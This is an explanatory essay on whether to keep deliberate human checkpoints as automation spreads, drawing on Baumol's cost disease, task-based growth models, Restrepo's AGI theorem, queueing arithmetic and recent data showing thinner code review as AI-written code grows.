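# Which tasks people should keep as deliberate checks in an automated economy

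## What does it mean to keep a human bottleneck on purpose?

A human bottleneck is a step in a process that can't go faster than the people who do it. Most such steps exist because no machine can do the work, or because a machine would cost more. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) propose deliberately keeping a few of these steps even after machines can do the work, so that people can still catch mistakes and refuse to go along with what an automated economy is doing.

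Suppose a company's AI system reads a supplier's invoice, matches it to an order, fills in the account number and prepares the transfer. No money moves until an employee in the accounts department reviews the payment and releases it. Her release is a checkpoint, a point where a process stops until a person decides whether it may continue. If the software cannot tell a real supplier from a fraudster, or would cost more than her salary to do so, the release is a natural bottleneck, a task people still do because machines cannot do it or cannot do it more cheaply. If the software could do the job but a law, a contract or the design of the payment system still requires a person, the release is a reserved task. A natural bottleneck can become a reserved task with no visible change in her work if the software improves and the rule stays.

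Having an employee approve each payment guarantees little by itself. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, and after several hundred correct payments she may approve one whose account number changed overnight. A human check is paper oversight if the rules require it and the records show it, but it does not change outcomes. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer has real control only if she has evidence she can use, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and some way to change what happens; without these, her approval is little more than a formality. An employee who sees only a name and a sum, or whose manager releases whatever she blocks, lacks that control.

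Software that asks for permission too often can produce the same result. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. These people approve so many requests that they stop looking closely at them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on how to build such software, recommends placing checkpoints where human judgement materially affects safety or usefulness, and letting routine work within declared limits proceed without them.

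A company can reserve a task for people without a law requiring it. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a procedure for a bank to decide role by role. The bank would automate a role only if doing so brings a net benefit of at least 15 percent and the role then scores below 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each of four risks: loss of unwritten know-how, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation, and damage to public trust. A final check on the weighted average catches roles with several moderate risks. If a role fails on benefit, know-how or resilience, the outcome is "preserve", and a person keeps the role. In the terms used here, a role that fails on benefit is a natural bottleneck, while one that fails on know-how or resilience is a reserved task.

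The authors work at the Santander AI Lab and say their settings are a research configuration, not the bank's official policy. They chose the weights by expert consensus and applied the procedure to stylised job profiles, so the paper shows that an organisation could write such a rule down, but gives no evidence that the employees it preserves would catch errors. The procedure issues a warning when machines account for 80 percent or more of the working time in a process, unless a regulator requires a person at any step. The formula has no term for how well that person checks.

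### Baumol's cost disease

The idea that a few human steps could hold back a whole economy goes back to the American economist William Baumol's work on the performing arts. Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, traced the money troubles of theatres and orchestras to the fact that in live performance the performer's labour is itself the product. They remarked, in a passage quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, that nobody had found a way to play a 45-minute Schubert quartet with much less than three man-hours of work. Yet Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* points out that musicians earn more today than they did in Beethoven's time, because a quartet has to pay its players enough to keep them from leaving for other work.

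If a car factory raises wages by 2 percent in a year and also makes 2 percent more cars per hour of labour, its labour cost per car stays the same. A quartet that raises wages by 2 percent gets no more music for it, so the labour cost of each concert rises by 2 percent. After 35 years at that rate, the concert costs twice as much relative to the car. Under this effect, called Baumol's cost disease, work whose productivity grows slowly becomes relatively more expensive because its wages follow those in work whose productivity grows fast.

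Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the observation into an argument about whole economies. He imagined two sectors in which wages rise together, while output per hour grows steadily in the first and never changes in the second. The cost per unit then stays level in the first sector and climbs without limit in the second. Customers may give up the expensive product, as the rich had largely given up large and stately houses, or they may keep paying, as families did for college. If society keeps the two outputs in a fixed proportion, "perhaps with the aid of government subsidy", an ever larger share of the workforce has to move into the second sector. With a constant workforce, the economy's growth then sinks towards zero.

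A reserved task imposes that fixed proportion. Suppose the employee in accounts spends six hours a day releasing sixty payments, six minutes on each, and AI then lets the company do ten times as much business. If a person must still release every payment, the company can hire nine more people, which is the cost disease. It can let 540 payments a day wait, which is the bottleneck. Or it can give her thirty-six seconds for each payment, which brings the check closer to paper oversight.

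Baumol called the division between the two kinds of work a matter of degree and conceded that the mass media had produced close substitutes for live performance. Coey (2025) goes further, arguing that when productivity soars in one sector and stalls in another, people have a strong incentive to invent substitutes for whatever the stalled sector makes. Coey also notes that measured growth can stall amid great abundance, because the products that became plentiful also became so cheap that they hardly count in the total. For the payment, the obvious substitute is automatic release, and a rule that reserves the task for a person bans that substitute.

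A slow task is a weak link only if it is so necessary that total output cannot grow far beyond what the task allows. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use this idea to argue that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may constrain growth. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below one, even a large amount of the other tasks cannot make up for the missing one. *Anti-automation policy as a bottleneck to economic growth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses an example from the researcher Tom Davidson. If machines can make bread and cheese at any speed but a person has to assemble the sandwiches, sandwiches get made only as fast as that person works. The release of payments is a weak link for a company only if it has no other way to pay its suppliers, such as switching to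 a bank without a release step.

### Catching errors, having leverage and buying time

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers who put a person into an automated process seldom explain what the person is for, and they list nine possible reasons. A person may correct the system, take over or shut it down in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, take the blame, serve as proof that somebody acted, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help users deal with the machine. Several of these reasons have nothing to do with accuracy. Three functions matter most to the argument for deliberate bottlenecks, and only two of them are on this list.

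The most familiar reason to keep a human check is to catch errors. This requires verification, which means finding out whether a piece of work is correct and does what was wanted. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system accuse people of fraud and begin to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong. Human review still left many false accusations in place, as 44 percent were wrong even where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others in ways that make the reviewers look better or worse, so the gap between the two figures is not a clean measure of what they contributed.

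Leverage is the power people have because others need their cooperation and they can withhold it. Crootof and colleagues do not include it. Their emergency stop and protected job come closest, but an employee can hold a protected job without anyone depending on it. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on who would share in the wealth from advanced AI, explains why leverage depends on being needed: "Strikes are pointless, because you can't withdraw labour no one wants." The employee in accounts has almost no leverage alone, because the company can give her button to a colleague. But if a government seized power illegally and everyone in the country with the authority to release payments refused to release its payments, it would have to bargain with them or find a way around them.

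A checkpoint can also create a useful delay. While a payment waits, the supplier may ring to say that its account number never changed, or the police may freeze the account. This corresponds to what Crootof and colleagues call friction. The delay is a weak reason to employ a person, because a timer that holds every large payment for a day does the same thing without the wages. A person adds something only by holding suspicious payments longer than the rest, which again depends on being able to recognise them.

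A task can therefore do well on one count and badly on the others. A careful auditor who reads a sample of last month's payments may find many errors, but the money has already gone out and nobody has to wait for the auditor's consent. An official whose signature a treasury needs has leverage even if she can't understand the accounts she is signing. A clerk who must wait an hour before approving each request, but approves them all, delays every request by an hour and stops none.

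### The argument in five premises

No single author makes the whole case for keeping human bottlenecks on purpose. Mckernon and Shovelain come closest in *Keep humans in the loop*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. They argue that people inside a system restrain its worst results because they feel for one another and can object. They treat an organisation as a network of people, and would automate the roles with few connections before the roles that everything else passes through. *Keep The Future Human*, a policy proposal, would also keep people centrally involved and not hand key decisions to AI. Neither work sets out the economics or tests whether the people kept in place would notice anything wrong. The full argument must draw on several separate literatures and needs five premises.

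1. Some tasks that people do are essential, and output cannot grow far beyond them. This comes from growth economics, and the relevant evidence is the long record of prices, wages and employment across industries, which economists interpret through models like Baumol's. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the idea to checking itself. As machines make doing things cheap, they argue, the limit on growth becomes the human capacity to verify what the machines did. That is a result from a model in which human time bounds verification, and it would weaken if machines could do more of the verifying reliably.

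2. Whoever does an essential task can see what is going on and can stop it. This belongs to work on the loss of human influence, above all Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, who hold that economies and states serve people partly because they cannot run without them. Evidence for it is historical: strikes, boycotts, officials who refused orders, and the conduct of governments that could live on oil revenue instead of their citizens' work. Seeing and stopping are separate abilities, too. The employee in accounts can stop a payment and still have no idea that it is one of four hundred in a fraud.

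3. Automation will take these tasks away from people unless a rule keeps them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose out to companies that hand control to AI. A legal analysis, *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), reaches a similar view of company boards, whose oversight remains essential only as long as people are at least competitive at some tasks, monitoring among them. Ben Jones, one of the economists behind the weak-link model, disagrees. By the account of the public broadcaster KQED, he reads the history of innovation as showing that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can resolve. If he is right, natural bottlenecks will keep people necessary and nobody has to reserve anything. Data on which jobs companies automate bear on this dispute, but they cannot settle it, because it concerns machines more capable than those in the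 data.

4. Somebody can make such a rule and enforce it. Here the sources are law and political economy, and the evidence is the record of existing oversight laws and of professions that have defended their work against machines. *Anti-automation policy as a bottleneck to economic growth* supplies considerations on both sides. Workers in essential industries may have enough political power to keep their jobs by law. But the post also gives Davidson's reply that explosive world growth would need only one country to remove the barriers, and its author puts the chance of the bottleneck scenario below one half. An inspector would also have to distinguish a real check from a recorded one, which is harder than confirming that somebody pressed the button.

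5. The person at the checkpoint can judge what passes. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, can test this directly. An experimenter can place seeded errors, known mistakes hidden among real cases, in front of a reviewer and count how many the reviewer finds. There are reasons to expect poor results. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relates, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people largely cannot do what the policies demand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in 1983 of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice when a machine does the work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, adds a difficulty peculiar to general-purpose AI. An officer can judge whether the output of a narrow tool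 makes sense in context, but when the system does the analysis itself, a proper review takes the time and expertise that the system was supposed to free.

The case for leverage depends on nearly all of this. For the employee's refusal to matter, her company must be unable to pay its suppliers without her, the rule must hold even when the company tries to escape it, and she must understand enough to know when to refuse. Her refusal can hurt the company because it depends on her, but that dependence also gives it a reason to remove her. A checkpoint that exists only to catch errors has fewer requirements. It can work in a company where releasing payments holds nothing up, as long as the employee can tell a bad payment from a good one and the payment stops when she says so.

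## Why do the tasks left to people limit the whole economy?

Whether slow human work can hold back an entire economy depends on how tasks combine into output. Economists usually study this with a task model, which treats everything an economy makes as the joint product of many separate tasks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied such a model to AI. Charles Jones has since extended it with Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write total output as

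Y = Z × [α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done. Each α is a weight for how important the task is. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Z stands for every other source of productivity, such as better product quality or less waste in how the economy uses its resources. Jones and Tonetti use a continuous range of tasks, so their version has an integral instead of a sum.

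Within a single task, people and machines can fully replace each other:

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

Kᵢ is the capital (machines and software) used for task i, and Lᵢ is the labour. The two ψ (psi) terms measure how much of the task one unit of capital or labour can do. A company gives the task to whichever is cheaper. If a machine rents for r and a worker earns w, the company uses the machine once r/ψₖᵢ is no higher than w/ψₗᵢ. Natural bottlenecks are the tasks for which the worker is still cheaper.

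Aghion, Jones and Jones kept the productivity of people and machines at each task constant and let the share of automated tasks rise on a fixed schedule. Jones and Tonetti let both productivities change over time, so that machines take over a task when they become good enough at it.

### An example with two tasks

Suppose there are two equally weighted tasks, one for people and one for machines. Z is 1, σ is 0.5 and people always produce 1 unit of their task. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −1, and the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1/H + 1/M), where H is human output and M is machine output. The table shows the results for this case and for an elasticity of 2.

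| Machine output | Total output (σ = 0.5) | Human task's share of cost (σ = 0.5) | Total output (σ = 2) | Human task's share of cost (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 4.33 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 30.25 | 9% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the total can never reach 2 while human output stays at 1. Raising machine output from 100 to 1,000 would lift the total only from 1.98 to about 2.00, while doubling human output instead would lift it to 3.92. In this two-task version of Baumol's cost disease, nearly all further growth depends on the human task, so a competitive market pays nearly all income to whoever performs it.

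With an elasticity of 2, the plentiful task makes up for the scarce one. Total output keeps growing and the human share of cost shrinks to 9 percent. The argument that human tasks limit the economy therefore holds only if the elasticity is below one.

If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that initially account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changed, the same formula implies that output would grow by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). In the two-task example, s and σ are both 0.5, which gives the ceiling of 2. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3.

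They also apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, by half with 0.5, and to more than three times its present level with 0.75. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the published version of an essay by Jones calculates that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, counted as half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same number with an elasticity of 0.2. These forecasts therefore depend heavily on the elasticity, which nobody can observe directly.

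### The evidence for an elasticity below one

Jones and Tonetti use a baseline of 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, down from 0.5 in their slides from January 2026. They start from studies of how easily companies substitute capital for labour. A review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, while two recent papers found 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. Those estimates include the effect of companies moving tasks from people to machines, which makes substitution look easier, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

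Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of their income on it. Computing's share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The amount of computing grew enormously, but its price fell even faster, as happens to the plentiful task in the example with an elasticity of 0.5. Jones (2026) gives an intuitive reason in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, which is that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

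This is good evidence that cheap computing has not replaced most other inputs so far. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the computers of the past 25 years mostly could not decide what to compute. The figures come from a 2024 release by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is too early to capture much of what companies now spend on AI. An average elasticity for a whole economy also cannot identify its weak links. The average could be 0.3 even if a particular company could drop its payment release step without losing any output.

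A longer record is consistent with this. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. As Conversable Economist notes, these figures can't show whether such inventions failed to speed up growth or were needed to keep it from slowing.

### Two simulated futures

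To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Research also consists of tasks, so machines gradually take it over too.

Since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. In one simulation that extends this trend, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady 2 percent growth.

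In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as they did in the American computer industry between 1987 and 2017, when they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person. Infinite income is impossible, so some other limit would take hold first. Jones later raised the 2040 growth figure to 13 percent in slides for a May 2026 talk.

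Both simulations use an elasticity of 0.3, and in both people get better at their own tasks by 0.5 percent a year. The large difference between them comes from how fast machines improve, and so how fast they take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti summarise it in a number they call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Approximately,

Φ ≈ [human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)] ÷ growth of total output

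The automation rate is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Growth keeps accelerating until it explodes if Φ is above one, and eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one. For private business, the automation rate is 1.7 percent and total output grows by 3 percent, so Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) ÷ 3, which is close to one. For the computer industry, the automation rate is about 4 percent and Φ is about two.

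A lower elasticity, σ, makes Φ smaller, which is how weak links restrain explosive growth. The full calculation for private business gives a Φ of 0.95, just under the threshold for explosive growth. With the elasticity of 0.5 that Jones and Tonetti used in January, Φ was 1.40 and growth did explode, though only after more than a century. Their forecast of slow growth over the next few decades is therefore more robust than any conclusion about the long run.

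Jones and Tonetti estimated the automation rate by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By this estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true automation rate were half as high, the lower bound on the machines' yearly lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

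They also compare three long-run outcomes. In one, machines eventually take over every task. In another, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. In the third, some human tasks always remain, but their share shrinks towards zero. In the private-business simulation, growth is practically the same in all three for about 75 years. After that, the version with permanent human tasks falls behind, and its growth slows towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. So 75 years of ordinary economic data might not be enough to tell whether any human bottleneck would last.

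### Do natural bottlenecks last?

Jones and Tonetti treat permanent human tasks as one possibility among several. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues that under two conditions no such task can remain essential. He analyses an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work.

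Restrepo separates two kinds of work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. For output to grow without limit, either the amount of this work or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. Supplementary work, which he called "accessory" in a draft of July 2025, can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, and its price does not rise without limit. Every weak link is a bottleneck by this definition. So is the human task in the table's example with an elasticity of 2, because one more unit of it would become ever more valuable even though the task does not cap output.

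Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, decision making, logistics and national security. For supplementary work, he suggests the arts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges. He offers these lists only as illustrations, since the boundary will depend on what people in the future want. His test is also purely economic, so even if an economy may be able to grow with a fixed number of judges, they would still matter to the people who appear before them.

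His first condition is that every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of computing, however large. The second is that the total supply of computing grows without limit. From these he proves that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

The proof first shows that output must grow without limit. Society could divide its computing equally among all kinds of work. Restrepo assumes that doubling every input doubles output, so output would then grow at least in proportion to computing, and the best possible plan can do no worse. If only people work on a bottleneck, the amount of that work cannot grow without limit, because there are only so many people. By the definition of a bottleneck, the value of one more unit of that work must then grow without limit. The value of an extra unit of computing does not rise in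 the long run, because computing keeps getting more plentiful. Eventually, one more unit of the human work is worth more than all the computing needed to reproduce it, and moving computing to that work raises output.

Suppose it takes a million units of computing to reproduce an hour of the accounts employee's work. She keeps the task as long as those units are more valuable elsewhere. As the company's business grows and her hours do not, each hour she spends releasing payments becomes more valuable to the company, until using the million units to release payments is worth more than using them elsewhere. This also explains why the machines and the people in Restrepo's economy do not simply specialise in what each does best. If the machines left a bottleneck to people, it would hold up all the other work.

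People may keep doing a task after it has been automated. The employee might still release payments alongside the software, for a wage equal to the value of the computing she saves. But if people stopped working, total output would fall to zero in the two-task example, whereas in Restrepo's long run the economy would lose only what they had been adding. In that long run wages stay positive, but labour's share of national income falls towards zero because computing keeps growing and the human workforce does not.

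How automation affects wages depends on what holds it back. If computing is scarce, companies automate a worker's easier tasks first, and wages adjust gradually. If the algorithms don't exist yet, people with a skill that machines lack can earn a large premium because nobody else can do the work. Their wages then drop abruptly when a machine can do the last of their tasks. High pay at a natural bottleneck therefore isn't evidence that the bottleneck will last.

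#### How secure are Restrepo's two conditions?

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, doubt both. They point out that computing may not be able to replace athletes, because people value sport partly for the human struggle in it. This is a fair objection to the claim that machines can do all work, but it is weak support for a lasting human bottleneck, because an economy can grow without more football matches. Thompson and colleagues also show that unlimited growth may not require machines to do every task, only a sufficient set of them. On that view, people could keep many jobs without limiting growth, as long as nobody else's output depends on those jobs.

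Their doubts about the supply of computing matter more. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. If computing becomes hard to expand, companies may find it cheaper to keep employing people even where machines could do the work. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain the cheaper option for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That analysis dates from 2024 and covers only vision, so it is weak evidence of what general-purpose systems will cost, but it shows that a natural bottleneck can outlast the technical ability to remove it.

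Other scarce resources can also become the weak link, such as rare minerals, which Thompson and colleagues mention, or land, which Conversable Economist mentions. These shortages could stop the economy from growing as Restrepo describes, but they would not make people necessary. In an economy short of energy, for example, power generation limits output, and the people who once did the paperwork gain no leverage over the economy.

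### Are Jones and Tonetti too slow?

Restrepo's theorem has no dates, so natural bottlenecks could last for generations without contradicting it. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, they last about that long. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal.

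Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes this timetable. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks growth requires, and expects the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The disagreement is mainly about when robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around the end of the decade, but reads Jones's slow simulation as implying the 2040s or later.

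Those who expect faster automation note that AI systems can now apply what they learn from one task to another, which earlier machines could not do, and that Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023. Bayesian Investor also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If machines can learn new work in general, the past rate of automation is a poor guide to the future rate. At 1.7 percent a year, machines would take about 40 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do, and at 4 percent about 17 years. A general-purpose robot run by AI could take on many of those tasks within a few years of its arrival.

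Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will still limit growth after 2030, but expects most of them to involve things like energy supply. If so, the elasticity between tasks would no longer protect human work. The argument is strongest for work at a computer, where AI has improved fastest. For physical work, it also depends on robots following the same pattern. The post cites two papers on robot dexterity to support this, but no record of robots replacing workers at scale.

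Writing about an earlier draft, Coey (2026) observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks together. Real companies would concentrate their research on the bottleneck. The model also does not distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas, so it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development in particular. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Each of these changes would probably make a natural bottleneck end sooner, but Coey does not build the alternative model and so cannot say by how much.

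Jones and Tonetti already partly answer these objections with their computer-sector simulation. They describe their two simulations as extremes and expect the real path to mix them. The range of possible dates is still wide, and the evidence for faster automation is stronger for office work than for care or construction. Most checkpoints, including the release of payments, are office work, so they may be automated sooner than the several decades Jones and Tonetti allow for overnight care of a dementia patient.

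If Restrepo is right, a human bottleneck can last only if the task is reserved for people. A law that forbids software to release payments breaks his first condition, because no amount of computing can then lawfully do the work. His theorem no longer applies to that task, and if the task is a weak link, the economy again fits the version of Jones and Tonetti's model where people keep some tasks for ever. The law has this effect only if it covers bottleneck work. Reserving supplementary work for people may protect their jobs, but the rest of the economy can grow without them. The law also changes nothing while people remain cheaper than machines at the task. The bottleneck depends on enforcement only after people lose that advantage.

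## What does it cost to reserve a task, and would the rule survive competition?

Reserving a task for people costs almost nothing when software has only just become as good as they are at it. The cost grows as machines improve, because the rest of the economy speeds up while the reserved task is still done at human speed.

The two-task model gives a rough idea of how fast. Suppose a law reserves 1 percent of tasks for people, measured by their share of costs when the law begins, and leaves the other 99 percent to machines. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output is

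1 ÷ (0.01/H + 0.99/M)

where H is human output at the reserved tasks and M is machine output at the rest. Without the law, machines would do everything and total output would be M. The table keeps H at 1. Its last column repeats the calculation with an elasticity of 0.3, the baseline that Jones and Tonetti use.

| Machine output | Total output with 1% reserved (σ = 0.5) | Loss against full automation (σ = 0.5) | Loss against full automation (σ = 0.3) |
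|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 8% | 39% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 91% | 99% |

Even after a loss of 91 percent, the economy is 91 times its original size. The law prevents the further growth that full automation would have brought. While the law stands, output can never exceed 100 times its original level if the elasticity is 0.5, or about 7 times if it is 0.3.

These losses are so large partly because H stays fixed. The loss depends only on the ratio of M to H, so a country can reduce it by putting more people on the reserved tasks. If everyone who used to do the other 99 percent of the work moved to the reserved tasks and did them equally well, H would rise to 100. With machine output at 1,000 and an elasticity of 0.5, the loss would then be 8 percent instead of 91. But the entire workforce would be doing reserved tasks such as approving payments, which is roughly the outcome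 Baumol's argument implies. A country can't add workers this way to a task that needs rare skills.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much a much broader restriction would have reduced productivity growth, meaning growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. This growth averaged 1.2 percent a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. At least 87 percent of it would have disappeared if businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, even with machines and people still improving at the tasks they already had. The roughly two thirds of tasks that people still did in 1950 would have slowed overall growth.

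The estimate falls to 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1. It also depends on ChatGPT's automation rates, and if those rates were halved, the loss that Jones and Tonetti can demonstrate would nearly vanish. Because the freeze would have reserved almost half of all the work in private business by 2023, the estimate is good evidence against a general ban on new automation but doesn't show much about the cost of reserving a few approvals.

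### Approving a rule instead of every payment

The losses in the table arise when a reserved task has to grow with the economy, as releasing every payment does. Suppose the employee in accounts instead approves the rules that software follows to release payments. One rule might let the software pay any invoice that matches an order if the supplier's account number has not changed for a year. Reviewing twelve such rules for half an hour each takes her six hours, whether the company makes 60 payments that day or 60,000. Each of her decisions covers more payments as the business grows, so H rises along with M and the loss stays close to zero. Her salary becomes a smaller and smaller part of the company's costs.

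Liang (*The Novelty Bottleneck*, 2026) explains why such savings are hard to achieve. Liang treats a job as a long series of small decisions, some of which need a person. The resulting limit on speed has the same form as Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, and matches the formula above when H is 1. Better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the amount of work as long as any fixed share of decisions needs a person.

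Exceptions alone can bring the problem back. If the software refers one payment in a hundred to the employee, 60,000 payments a day produce 600 referrals, which would take 60 hours at six minutes each. Errors that build up over a long job have a similar effect. Suppose each step is 99 percent reliable and the company wants at least an 80 percent chance that nothing has gone wrong since the last check. By Liang's formula, a person must check every 22 steps. If each step is 99.9 percent reliable, a check every 223 steps is enough, but if the work also grows tenfold, the person must make about as many checks as before.

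Liang recognises that one high-level instruction can settle many later decisions, as the employee's rules do, and that automatic tests can replace some human checking. Liang still expects human effort to grow almost in proportion to the work in practice, but the paper's simulations cannot confirm this because their results follow from its own assumptions. A company can also fix the workload. It could give the employee the 60 most unusual payments each day and accept that she will see a smaller share as the total grows.

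Approving rules has its own disadvantages. A mistake in one rule affects every payment that the rule covers, and a fraudster who learns about the one-year condition can wait a year. The employee also gives up most of her leverage, because if she stops work, the software keeps paying suppliers under the rules she has already approved, unless those rules expire and need her approval again.

### Why queues form before reviewers run out of time

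If a person does have to review every case, delays become serious well before the work exceeds the available hours. At six minutes a payment, the employee can handle 10 an hour. If payments arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the standard model of a queue gives the average time from arrival to release as

1 ÷ (10 − arrivals per hour)

measured in hours. At 5 arrivals an hour, a payment takes 12 minutes on average. At 9 an hour it takes 1 hour, and at 9.9 it takes 10 hours, with about 99 payments in her queue at any time. Business has grown by only 10 percent between the last two cases. At 10 arrivals an hour or more, the queue grows without limit.

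These are long-run averages, so an office that clears its queue every evening would not see a ten-hour delay. Adding a second reviewer who shares the queue is a fairly cheap remedy, and it cuts the average delay at 9.9 arrivals from 10 hours to about 8 minutes. But each reviewer then has nothing to review for about half the day, which makes the second job an obvious one to cut for a manager who wants to save money.

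### What happened to code review

Software development offers some of the best current evidence, because AI has made writing code much faster than checking it. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from a company whose technology chief had asked in June 2025 for twice as many completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

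By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The company's total had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company responded in all the ways open to the accounts department in the earlier example. More people reviewed, changes written with AI took about 20 percent longer than others to get from their first human review to completion, and people checked less. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Automated review spread from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests.

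The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The missing reviews may not have caught much anyway, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues point out that reversals miss most defects, as well as code that has become hard to maintain. They also studied a single company with no limit on its AI spending, so its output may have grown more than most companies' would.

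Other organisations show a similar decline in the depth of review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. On changes made with AI, human reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines by June 2026 as in early 2024. On other changes, they wrote 46 percent as many. Yet people still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes made without AI, the same share as before, so counting reviews would have missed most of the decline. Handing reviews to AI may not relieve the pressure either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no sign that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume, though teams may adopt it because their workloads are already heavy.

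*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the extra code developers produce with AI reaches users. The study combined public activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used AI. For more than 100,000 developers, it compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of saved code changes by 180 percent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 percent, and releases of finished software by only 30 percent.

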